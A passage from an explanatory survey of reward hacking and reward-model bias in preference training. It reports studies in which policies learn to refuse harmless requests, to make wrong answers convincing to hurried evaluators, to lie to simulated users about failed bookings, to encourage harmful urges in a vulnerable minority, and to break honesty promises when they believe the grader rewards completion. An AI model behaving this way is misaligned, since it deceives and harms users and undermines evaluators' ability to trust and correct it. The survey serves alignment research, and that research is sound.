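So few biased pairs probably sufficed because the other pairs contained no information about the feature, just as the comparisons between A and B contained none about C in the examples of lucky labels. A few hundred biased pairs would matter less in a dataset where formatted answers often lost.

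To see whether policies pick up the bias, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B models against these reward models, using slightly more biased data (at least 1.4%). DPO increased the use of bold text and lists by an amount that depended on which bias they had added. The policy used more formatting even when trained against the reward model without added pairs.

Iterative DPO, which collects new answers from the policy in each round, increased formatting more than a single round of DPO did with the same total number of prompts. PPO also increased formatting more than a single round of DPO did. New answers let the policy keep finding ways to exploit the reward model. But they may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also updated the reference model in each round of iterative DPO, which let the policy move further from its starting point.

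The bias can also reach a policy without anyone adding biased pairs, as happened with the list-writing assistant that Eisenstein and colleagues trained.

One remedy is to delete all the formatted answers, but this removed 57% of the pairs in one of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, and the resulting reward model was worse at judging ordinary answers. Training a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, worked better. An extra term in the loss discouraged the quality output from varying with the amount of formatting. Preferences for bold text and lists fell from about 90% to between 50% and 53%, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere.

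### Goblins and other verbal habits

A reward can also favour particular words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit later grew stronger.

OpenAI traced the problem to "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which made goblins about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for a nerdy style tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same training task.

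The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As creature words became more common under the Nerdy prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI also found many of these words in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. Answers from one model can become training examples for another, so a habit can survive after the original reward is gone. GPT-5.5 used the words more often than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

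This case is unusual because OpenAI found the bias in both the reward and a widely used model. It shows how a policy can pick up a small quirk in a reward. However, OpenAI did not say whether it had trained this reward on preference pairs, so the quirk may not have come from human labels.

### Signs of authority

An answer can look more reliable if it cites court cases or uses legal jargon, even when these add nothing. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested whether this misleads reward models. Lawyers helped to write good answers to questions about law, policy and compliance, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one with a particular fault while keeping its length about the same. The researchers then counted how often eight reward models preferred the good version:

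| Fault | Average | Worst model | Models below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sources | 77% | 34% | 2 |
| Heavier legal jargon | 78% | 61% | 0 |
| Irrelevant extra citations | 71% | 46% | 1 |
| Removal of necessary caveats | 60% | 21% | 2 |

False authority usually doesn't mislead most of these reward models. Removing caveats such as "generally" misled them more often, which fits the bias against hedging.

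An average of 77% still leaves plenty of cases that best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning could exploit. But the test does not fully isolate the signs of authority. In one published pair about a landlord-tenant dispute, the faulty answer cites an invented case but also omits advice about responding to the court and finding legal aid, so a reward model might prefer the good answer because it is more complete, without detecting the false citation. Liu and colleagues tested only reward models, so their results do not show whether policies learn to invent sources.

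### Position and model style

Fein and colleagues also gave reward models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct option between positions A and D. An unbiased reward model would be equally accurate wherever the correct option appeared. The older model strongly favoured the last option, and its accuracy on school mathematics questions had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across positions. The newer models' accuracy varied less, but they still favoured some positions.

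The bias also appeared when a question listed the options in an ordinary sentence. One of the best reward models was 24 points more accurate on mathematics questions when the correct option came first than when it came last. The same model showed no difference on BigBench, a more varied set of tasks. Users often ask a chatbot to choose between several options, so a policy could learn to favour the first one mentioned.

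To test for a preference for one model's style, Fein and colleagues measured how likely each of ten language models was to write a given answer, adjusted for the answer's length. They compared each model's result with the median of the other nine. For instance, an answer counts as typical of Qwen2.5-7B if that model was unusually likely to write it. They then checked whether rewards rose or fell with this measure across 4,800 answers.

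The correlations between style and reward were mostly weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value. The strongest was 0.37, so style could account for about 14% of the variation in reward rankings. All five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B.

This is less convincing evidence of a spurious feature than the experiments on confidence and formatting, because the answers also differed in content. If text typical of Qwen2.5-7B tends to be better, a good reward model should score it higher. Reward models also did not simply favour the model they were built on. One built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with that model's style, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Fein and colleagues did not train policies, so they could not tell whether a policy would pick up the reward models' preferences for position or style.

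### Refusals, templates and loss of variety

A policy may also learn to refuse harmless requests or to give the same answer to every prompt. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced both failures in Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images. The models had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones, but one reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly encouraged refusal.

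A much larger model classed 43% of the answers from the 2-billion-parameter model as reward hacking, and 18% of those from the 32-billion-parameter model. Even with the 32-billion-parameter model, more than half of the answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. Adding keywords from correct answers to the reward lowered the reward hacking rates to 26% and 12%.

Yao and colleagues also tested an extreme reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 point for anything else. Depending on the algorithm and model size, the judge classed between 46% and 68% of answers as reward hacking. This result is weak evidence about ordinary preference training, because the researchers wrote a rule that rewarded a template.

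None of the rewards in these safety experiments came from human preferences. The experiments show that a policy will learn to refuse when refusal is rewarded, but not that reward models trained on preferences reward refusal. Liu and colleagues' benchmark offers some evidence about such models, since one of the faults it tests is replacing a legal answer with disclaimers. The eight reward models scored the real answer higher 87% of the time on average, so they did not generally reward evasion.

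Policies can still become evasive under a learned reward, like those in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that stopped answering many ordinary factual questions.

A reward model can also reduce variety without favouring any particular template. If several answers have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their relative frequencies from the reference model. But labellers may slightly prefer familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias. Suppose this adds a · log π_ref(y|x) to the reward. For equally good answers, the optimal policy is then proportional to

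π_ref(y|x)^(1 + a/β)

An exponent above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. For example, suppose the reference model tells three equally good jokes, and β = 0.1:

| Strength of bias, a | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 4% | 0.4% |

When the reference model is twice as likely to write one of two equally good answers, labellers would choose that more familiar answer only 52% of the time if a = 0.1, and 59% of the time if a = 0.5. A slight preference for familiar answers in the labels could therefore cause a large loss of variety, although this calculation does not measure how strong the preference is in real data.

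### Which biases can a simple correction remove?

Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from reward models without retraining them. Just before a reward model gives its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers took the average vector for answers with a feature, such as hedging, and subtracted the average for answers without it. The result is a direction that represents the feature. They then removed the part of each answer's vector that lay along this direction:

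corrected vector = h − α(p · h)p

Here h is the answer's vector and p is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product p · h measures how far h extends in that direction, and α sets how much of this component the correction removes. Setting α = 1 removes all of it.

For example, suppose a plain answer has the vector (3, 4), its hedged version has (1, 4), and the reward is half the first number plus the second. The plain answer scores 5.5 and the hedged one 4.5. If hedging changes only the first number, p lies along the first axis, and the correction turns both vectors into (0, 4), so both answers score 4.

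The method almost eliminated the average penalty of 22.6 points for hedging, and accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. It also reduced length bias in most of the models. It reduced position bias greatly in the older model, but only slightly or not at all in some newer ones.

Removing the whole direction can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues measured how strongly each reward model's preferred confidence level (low, medium or high) correlated with whether the model could identify the correct answer. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing only half of the direction preserved the correlation in the second model.

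Fein and colleagues distinguish biases that removing a simple direction largely corrects (length, uncertainty and position) from those that are harder to correct this way (sycophancy and model style). Sycophancy is difficult because agreeing with a user who is right looks much like agreeing with one who is wrong. In one reward model, the correction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions on BigBench only from 55% to 52%. But on questions the model had previously got wrong, it cut agreement with correct suggestions from 78% to 20%.

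They also tested the distinction in another way. They trained a simple classifier to detect each feature from the reward model's vectors, removed the direction it used, and trained a new classifier on what remained. A score of 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means chance:

| Feature | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
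| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Sycophancy (deserved or undeserved agreement) | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

The sycophancy result supports the distinction, because the classifier could hardly tell deserved from undeserved agreement even before the removal. The model style result supports it less clearly, because removing one direction brought detection of style close to chance, much as it did for position. Fein and colleagues argue that style is too closely tied to content for a single correction to work. They may be right, but this test does not establish it.

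Liu and colleagues' method, HARVE, uses nearly the same operation, but it removes directions from the weights that turn the vector into a score rather than from the vector itself. The effect is the same when the score is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. The methods differ mainly in how they choose directions. Fein and colleagues use pairs that differ in one feature, whereas HARVE uses pairs in which the reward model preferred the faulty answer. HARVE also removes the directions for three or four faults at once.

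HARVE made reward models prefer the good answer an average of 21 percentage points more often on the faults it targeted. Fine-tuning on the same examples gained only about 7 points. To understand why HARVE worked, Liu and colleagues split each direction into general style and everything else. Removing only the style part had almost no effect, and removing only the rest gained 5 points, but removing the full directions gained 17.

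That is consistent with Fein and colleagues' success with single directions. When researchers add one sentence of hedging to an otherwise identical answer, a single direction may capture nearly all of the difference. An answer with invented citations may also differ in tone, detail and completeness, so a correction has to handle several features together. Neither group trained a policy against its corrected reward models, so we don't yet know how well these corrections hold up when a policy is trained to maximize the corrected reward.

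## Can preference training teach a model to persuade its evaluators of false answers?

A reward model that overrates bold text makes a fixed error, and people reading the policy's answers can usually notice the excess bolding. Training might also teach the policy to give false answers that people accept. The labels would then become less reliable as the policy changed, even if the evaluators stayed just as careful.

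Suppose a model is right half the time, and one in five of its wrong answers is convincing. Evaluators approve 80% of the correct answers, 80% of the convincing wrong ones and 30% of the other wrong ones. Overall, they approve 60% of answers, and two thirds of those are correct. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, approval rises to 80%, but only half of the approved answers are correct, the same share as without any checking.

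Collecting new judgements during training would not help, because the new labels would contain the same mistakes.

### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks with known correct answers. One was QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, in which the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The study trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

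For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

The experiment used three rewards. The first came from a reward model trained on people's ratings of answers to the reading questions, and the second from a general reward model trained on about 39,000 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. The third, used in the programming task, went to programs that passed the two easiest tests.

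| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings.

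In the programming task, approval and wrong verdicts rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval was for incorrect programs. With the task-specific reward model, wrong verdicts rose much more than approval, so evaluators must have rejected more correct answers as well as accepting more wrong ones. They ended up less accurate than chance.

Carelessness does not seem to explain this. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, depending on the setting. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

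Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, their fallacies were subtler, and their evidence looked relevant even when the model had invented it or picked it selectively. Wrong programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test set, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58%.

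Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests the imperfect rewards, rather than PPO itself, caused most of the effect.

### How realistic was the setup?

Only the general reward model was trained on preference pairs, so the setting that used it bears most directly on preference training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) tried to reproduce this setting in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the original code had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the policy. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened text. The reward model received none of the passage.

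A policy that answered the remaining questions perfectly and guessed on the others would be right about 57% of the time, and the original model was already right about 52% of the time. Training therefore had little room to improve correctness but plenty to improve the arguments, which the reward model could judge only by how plausible they sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the proxy reward rose with it. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy did not fall but stayed close to chance.

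This is a serious but inconclusive objection to the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people. The new experiment had no human evaluators, and nobody checked whether the model's wrong answers, which made up 28% of the total, had become more convincing.

The critique also casts less doubt on the programming result than on the reading results. The original code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues write in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

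In a reply included in the LessWrong version, Wen's team says that many developers lack the computing power for long inputs, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates labellers who have no time to check it. The second point is partly convincing, since people often rate answers they cannot verify, but it does not justify hiding most of the passage from the policy.

The reading experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that training will mainly improve persuasion if the policy cannot work out the right answer and its reward cannot detect a wrong one. This could still matter for questions too hard for both the model and its labellers.

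The programming reward was a hand-written rule rather than a learned reward model, but it approximated the verdicts of hurried evaluators quite well. It correlated with those verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). The full set of tests, which defined correctness, correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

The time limits restrict what the experiment can show about experts. At an ordinary reading speed, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes, so evaluators with three minutes could only skim it. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, which shows that patient readers could find the errors. The result is still relevant to preference training, because many preference labels come from people in a hurry. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so we cannot tell how quickly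 the effect would shrink with more time or skill.

### Training on users' own ratings

A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only forms of persuasion that work on annotators in general. When users rate their own conversations, the model can also learn which answers please which users.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with users simulated by another language model, which also rated the answers. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs of answers. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics.

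Although the model had gone through safety training, it began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged users to act on destructive urges and falsely told them that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in similar ways.

In one experiment with conversations about personal problems, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave it to them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

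Such a small minority can be enough because the best answer to one user need not affect the answers to others. Suppose a harmful answer earns 1 point from 2% of users and loses 1 point with everyone else. Giving it would lose 0.96 points on average if the policy could not tell users apart, but a policy that can identify the 2% gains a point each time it gives them the answer and loses nothing with other users. Similarly, the exact solution to the RLHF objective for a given prompt depends on the rewards only for answers to that prompt, not on how common the prompt is.

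Average scores can miss this behaviour. If the model acts harmfully in 90% of its conversations with 2% of users, the overall rate is 1.8%. A standard test whose prompts do not resemble those users' messages may not detect it. When Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with such users as 2% of the total scored about the same as the original.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began discouraging users from booking, which is harder to notice.

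These experiments show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real users give it. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm, and they describe the setup for risky decisions as unrealistic. In the 2% experiment, the descriptions also included a hint that the vulnerable users were gullible, although the result held without it.

Carroll worked on both this study and the critique of Wen and colleagues. The critique accepts that training on user feedback has led deployed models to mislead people, but questions how much this happens when paid annotators supply the labels. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, which added users' ratings to the reward, fits that distinction.

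### When the evaluator is an AI

Language models now supply many preference labels, and they share some of people's weaknesses, such as a liking for bold text.

People and AI judges also make mistakes when they lack information. In the booking task, the simulated users could not see that the booking had failed, and in the reading task, the reward model could not see the passage. A more capable evaluator would have had much the same difficulty, but access to the missing facts would have helped a great deal.

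Relying on a single judge causes other problems. If 100 annotators label equal shares of a dataset and each has a different quirk, any one quirk affects about 1% of the labels. If one model labels everything, its quirk can affect every label, which gives the policy a much stronger incentive to learn it. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that AI feedback trains the policy towards another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots. They also warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

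Developers often give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. This makes the judge's standards easier to inspect, but answers aren't penalized for faults that the rubric leaves out. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem as compression, in which a flawed score can be the same for a valid proof and a fabricated one. A rubric can also include a bad criterion. For example, the grading instructions in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment rewarded a model for avoiding contentious corrections.

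Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to filter harmful behaviour out of the training data. It removed much of this behaviour from conversations about personal problems and politics, where the harm was obvious, but missed much more in conversations about bookings and risky decisions, where the manipulation was subtler. Even where the filter worked well, the model could learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. A current judge might catch more than GPT-4o-mini, which is now old, but the models being trained have also become more capable.

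### Fitting the grader or aiming to please it

All of these results could arise without the model reasoning about its evaluator, because training could have reinforced whatever arguments scored well. But a model might also work out what its evaluator rewards and aim for that. The two kinds of model behave the same way as long as the evaluator rewards what the developer intended.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs. The work concerns reinforcement learning in general, not preference training specifically.

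The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents might claim that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. For the other copy, they claim the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is then

logit(p₁) − logit(p₂), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p₁ and p₂ are how often the first and second copies use double quotation marks. A positive number means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents need to put the grader and the users in conflict because models tend to act as if different authorities agree. In early trials with a single authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style that the documents attributed to EU law, as if the leadership would endorse the law.

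To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, on average, across 14 coding evaluations. Their choices in conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little.

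One test measured how often a model broke an explicit promise to be honest in order to complete a task. The documents claimed either that the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
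| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and usually broke it otherwise. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also drew attention to honesty in general, because both sets made the early version break fewer promises than it had originally. This could affect the rate of broken promises under each set, but it does not easily explain why the gap between the two sets was so much larger in the late version.

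The models' written reasoning would have been a poor substitute for this test, because the two o3 versions reasoned explicitly about graders at nearly the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts from the researchers' evaluations of reward-seeking.

Training a model to cheat on tests also made it more reward-seeking. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Exploiting a faulty reward may therefore teach a model to attend to graders in other settings.

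More training examples may not remove this tendency. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will behave well on the new examples and earn a high reward, so training has nothing to correct. But Højmark and colleagues measured the tendency only in coding tasks and stress that it can vary with context. A chat model trained on preferences might attend to its reward model mainly in conversation, or not at all. These coding results do not show that the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment represented their evaluators' beliefs.

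Reward-seeking could spread during training even if no reward favoured it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this possibility with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. In a small simulation where the reward depended only on the quality of an action, traits that tended to accompany quality still became more common, while those associated with poor quality became rarer. The equation closely predicted both changes.

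Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula for sycophancy has the same form. Suppose a model reasons about its grader when producing 10% of its answers, and those answers score 0.1 points higher than the others. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy reasons about the grader for about 23% of its answers, even if the reward model's input never includes the reasoning.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it with several models and training methods. Like Højmark and colleagues' work, it is about reinforcement learning as a whole.

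A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied. A trick that works in only one of 100 equally common tasks earns a reward in 1% of training, whereas working out what the grader rewards could help in every task. The same argument might apply to preference training, which also covers a wide range of prompts, often with a single reward model. Testing this would require measuring reward-seeking at several stages of preference training, as Højmark and colleagues did for o3.

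## Does removing one bias solve the problem?

When developers find that a reward model favours long or flattering answers, they can correct for that feature and train again. But spurious features often occur together, so correcting for one can change how much the policy relies on another. Lamparth and colleagues call this change reward bias substitution when the answers also get worse or fail to improve.

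Suppose a reference model hedges half of its answers, hedging adds 20 tokens, and the reward model scores hedged and plain answers equally. To shorten the answers, a developer subtracts 1 point per 100 tokens, so hedged answers now score 0.2 points lower than plain ones. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy hedges only 12% of its answers, down from 50%, even though the penalty applies only to length.

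### A length penalty with side effects

To look for this effect in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens in y) / 100

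They ran 600 training steps on UltraFeedback prompts with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, using four random seeds for each value. They then asked each policy 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. These are the averages:

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
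| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence carries no information about which answers are right. With the larger penalty, the policy became less accurate and more confident, and its confidence became a worse guide to correctness. Training without a penalty did not noticeably change any of these three measures, so the penalty caused the damage. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

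Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to exploit the reward moved from length to confidence. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models already give higher scores to confident wording, as Fein and colleagues and others have found. This explanation is plausible, but the results only partly support it. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and about four fifths of that growth came from the fall in accuracy. Higher scores for confident wording do not by themselves explain why the policy could no longer answer questions it used to get right. Stating a high probability also takes no fewer tokens than stating a low one, so the habit of sounding confident would have had to carry over from the training prompts, where dropping a hedge did save tokens.

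A more direct test would check whether the reward model scores the policy's more confident answers higher when length is held constant. Lamparth and colleagues expect that it does but have not tested this. There is little evidence against them. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining reward models, reports that a Skywork reward model scored confident answers lower, but the test used only two pairs of answers.

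The size of the penalty matters too. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and λ = 4 brought them back to about their original length. At that setting, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The obvious harm came at λ = 8, when answers became 22 tokens shorter than before training. The size of the accuracy loss on TriviaQA is uncertain even at that setting, because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy ran from 29% to 52%.

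All twelve runs used the same small policy, reward model and set of prompts. Lamparth and colleagues cite related evidence from Miao and colleagues, who applied a similar penalty with PPO to three models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Those policies still got worse late in training, mainly by refusing too often, but nobody measured whether they refused more than policies trained without the penalty. The effect has a precedent in image recognition, where training a classifier to ignore one misleading cue made it rely more on another.

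### Testing on fixed answers and on the policy's answers

Developers often test a correction on a fixed set of answers. They might fit a line relating reward to length across the set, subtract it from the scores, and confirm that the remaining scores no longer depend on length. The check is bound to succeed on that set, because they fitted the line to the same answers. But a policy trained against the corrected reward will write different answers, in which length, confidence and quality may be related differently.

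Lamparth and colleagues therefore judge a correction by comparing two policies, one trained against the original reward and one against the corrected reward. The outcome depends on what happens to the true reward and to spurious features other than the one the developer targeted:

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | At least one changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
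| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

The training experiment with λ = 8 belongs in the bottom right cell if TriviaQA accuracy is the proxy for the true reward. If the proxy were MMLU accuracy, which hardly changed, the same runs would count as neutral substitution.

The choice of fixed set can also affect the outcome, because developers use it to calculate the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that rose ever more steeply with the targeted feature. When they changed only the feature's average level in the fixed set, the outcome changed from harmful substitution to success with side effects.

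### What a fixed set cannot reveal

The impossibility theorem applies to every statistic a developer could calculate from a fixed set of answers, including ranking accuracy and win rates. All of these statistics can be identical in four situations that lead, respectively, to success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

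The proof describes each answer by three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, the reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length. The three numbers are uncorrelated in the fixed set. The four situations share this set, the reward model and the correction, and differ only in the reference model.

If the features of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution, training changes each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. This is a special case of the covariance formula that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy. Removing length from the reward therefore lowers the average of any feature that is positively correlated with length, and raises the average of any feature that is negatively correlated with it. With β = 1 and every feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1, these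 are the effects of the correction:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

No test on the fixed set can tell these rows apart, because the correlations that matter are those in the reference model's answers.

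In the third row, confidence falls, so the policy has lost quality without acquiring a new bias. The formal definition counts any change in another spurious feature as "substitution", even a welcome one, so it is broader than the word's ordinary meaning. But the proof also holds if length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, in which case confidence rises. A negative correlation is also more realistic if hedged answers tend to be longer.

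The theorem holds only if the fixed set differs from the reference model's own answers. If the answers come from the reference model and β is known, a developer can estimate the optimal policy's behaviour without training it by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference model seldom writes, since a sample will contain few of them. The theorem shows only that the four situations can exist, so fixed sets may still predict the results of training fairly well in practice.

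A correction can also change the scale of the rewards, which ranking accuracy does not measure. Suppose the reward is 0.5 × length + confidence + quality, and length has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with quality. Removing length raises the standard deviation of the reward from 1.12 to 1.41, because length had offset some of the variation in the other two. This has about the same effect as cutting β by a fifth. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction.

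The paper's second theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome if they know the average true reward and the average of every spurious feature under both policies. The proof is short because these averages define the outcomes. They are hard to obtain, however, because the true reward of open-ended answers is unknown and the list of spurious features may be incomplete. An average can also hide a change, for example if a policy becomes overconfident on some questions and too hesitant on others.

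The second theorem also covers DPO, since it requires only the two policies. The impossibility theorem extends to corrections applied directly to DPO's implicit reward. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same result for methods that change DPO's loss or data, but have not proved it.

### Re-testing two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections for length bias using best-of-N. One, proposed by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction from the reward model's internal vectors. The other, by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve to the relation between reward and length and subtracts that curve from the scores. Five reward models each chose from 64 answers per prompt, all written by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

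Judged on all prompts together, subtracting the curve worked very well. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval's prompts. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. This table shows the average correlation within prompts, and how often a judge preferred the answer chosen after the correction to the one chosen before it, adjusting for length:

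| Reward model | Correlation before | After removing direction | After subtracting curve | Win rate, direction | Win rate, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| RewardBench 2 Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.14 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
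| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.23 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Subtracting the curve made all three Skywork models favour shorter answers. This can happen when prompts that call for long answers also tend to receive high scores. Length and reward then rise together across all prompts, even if length doesn't affect reward among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the overall trend penalises the longer answers to each prompt for a pattern caused by differences between prompts.

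A developer could have found this problem by calculating correlations within prompts, without training a policy. The second row better supports the argument that fixed-set tests are insufficient. Removing the direction brought that reward model's correlation within prompts close to zero, yet its choices got worse. On GSM8K, subtracting the curve lowered the same model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%, while removing the direction left it almost unchanged.

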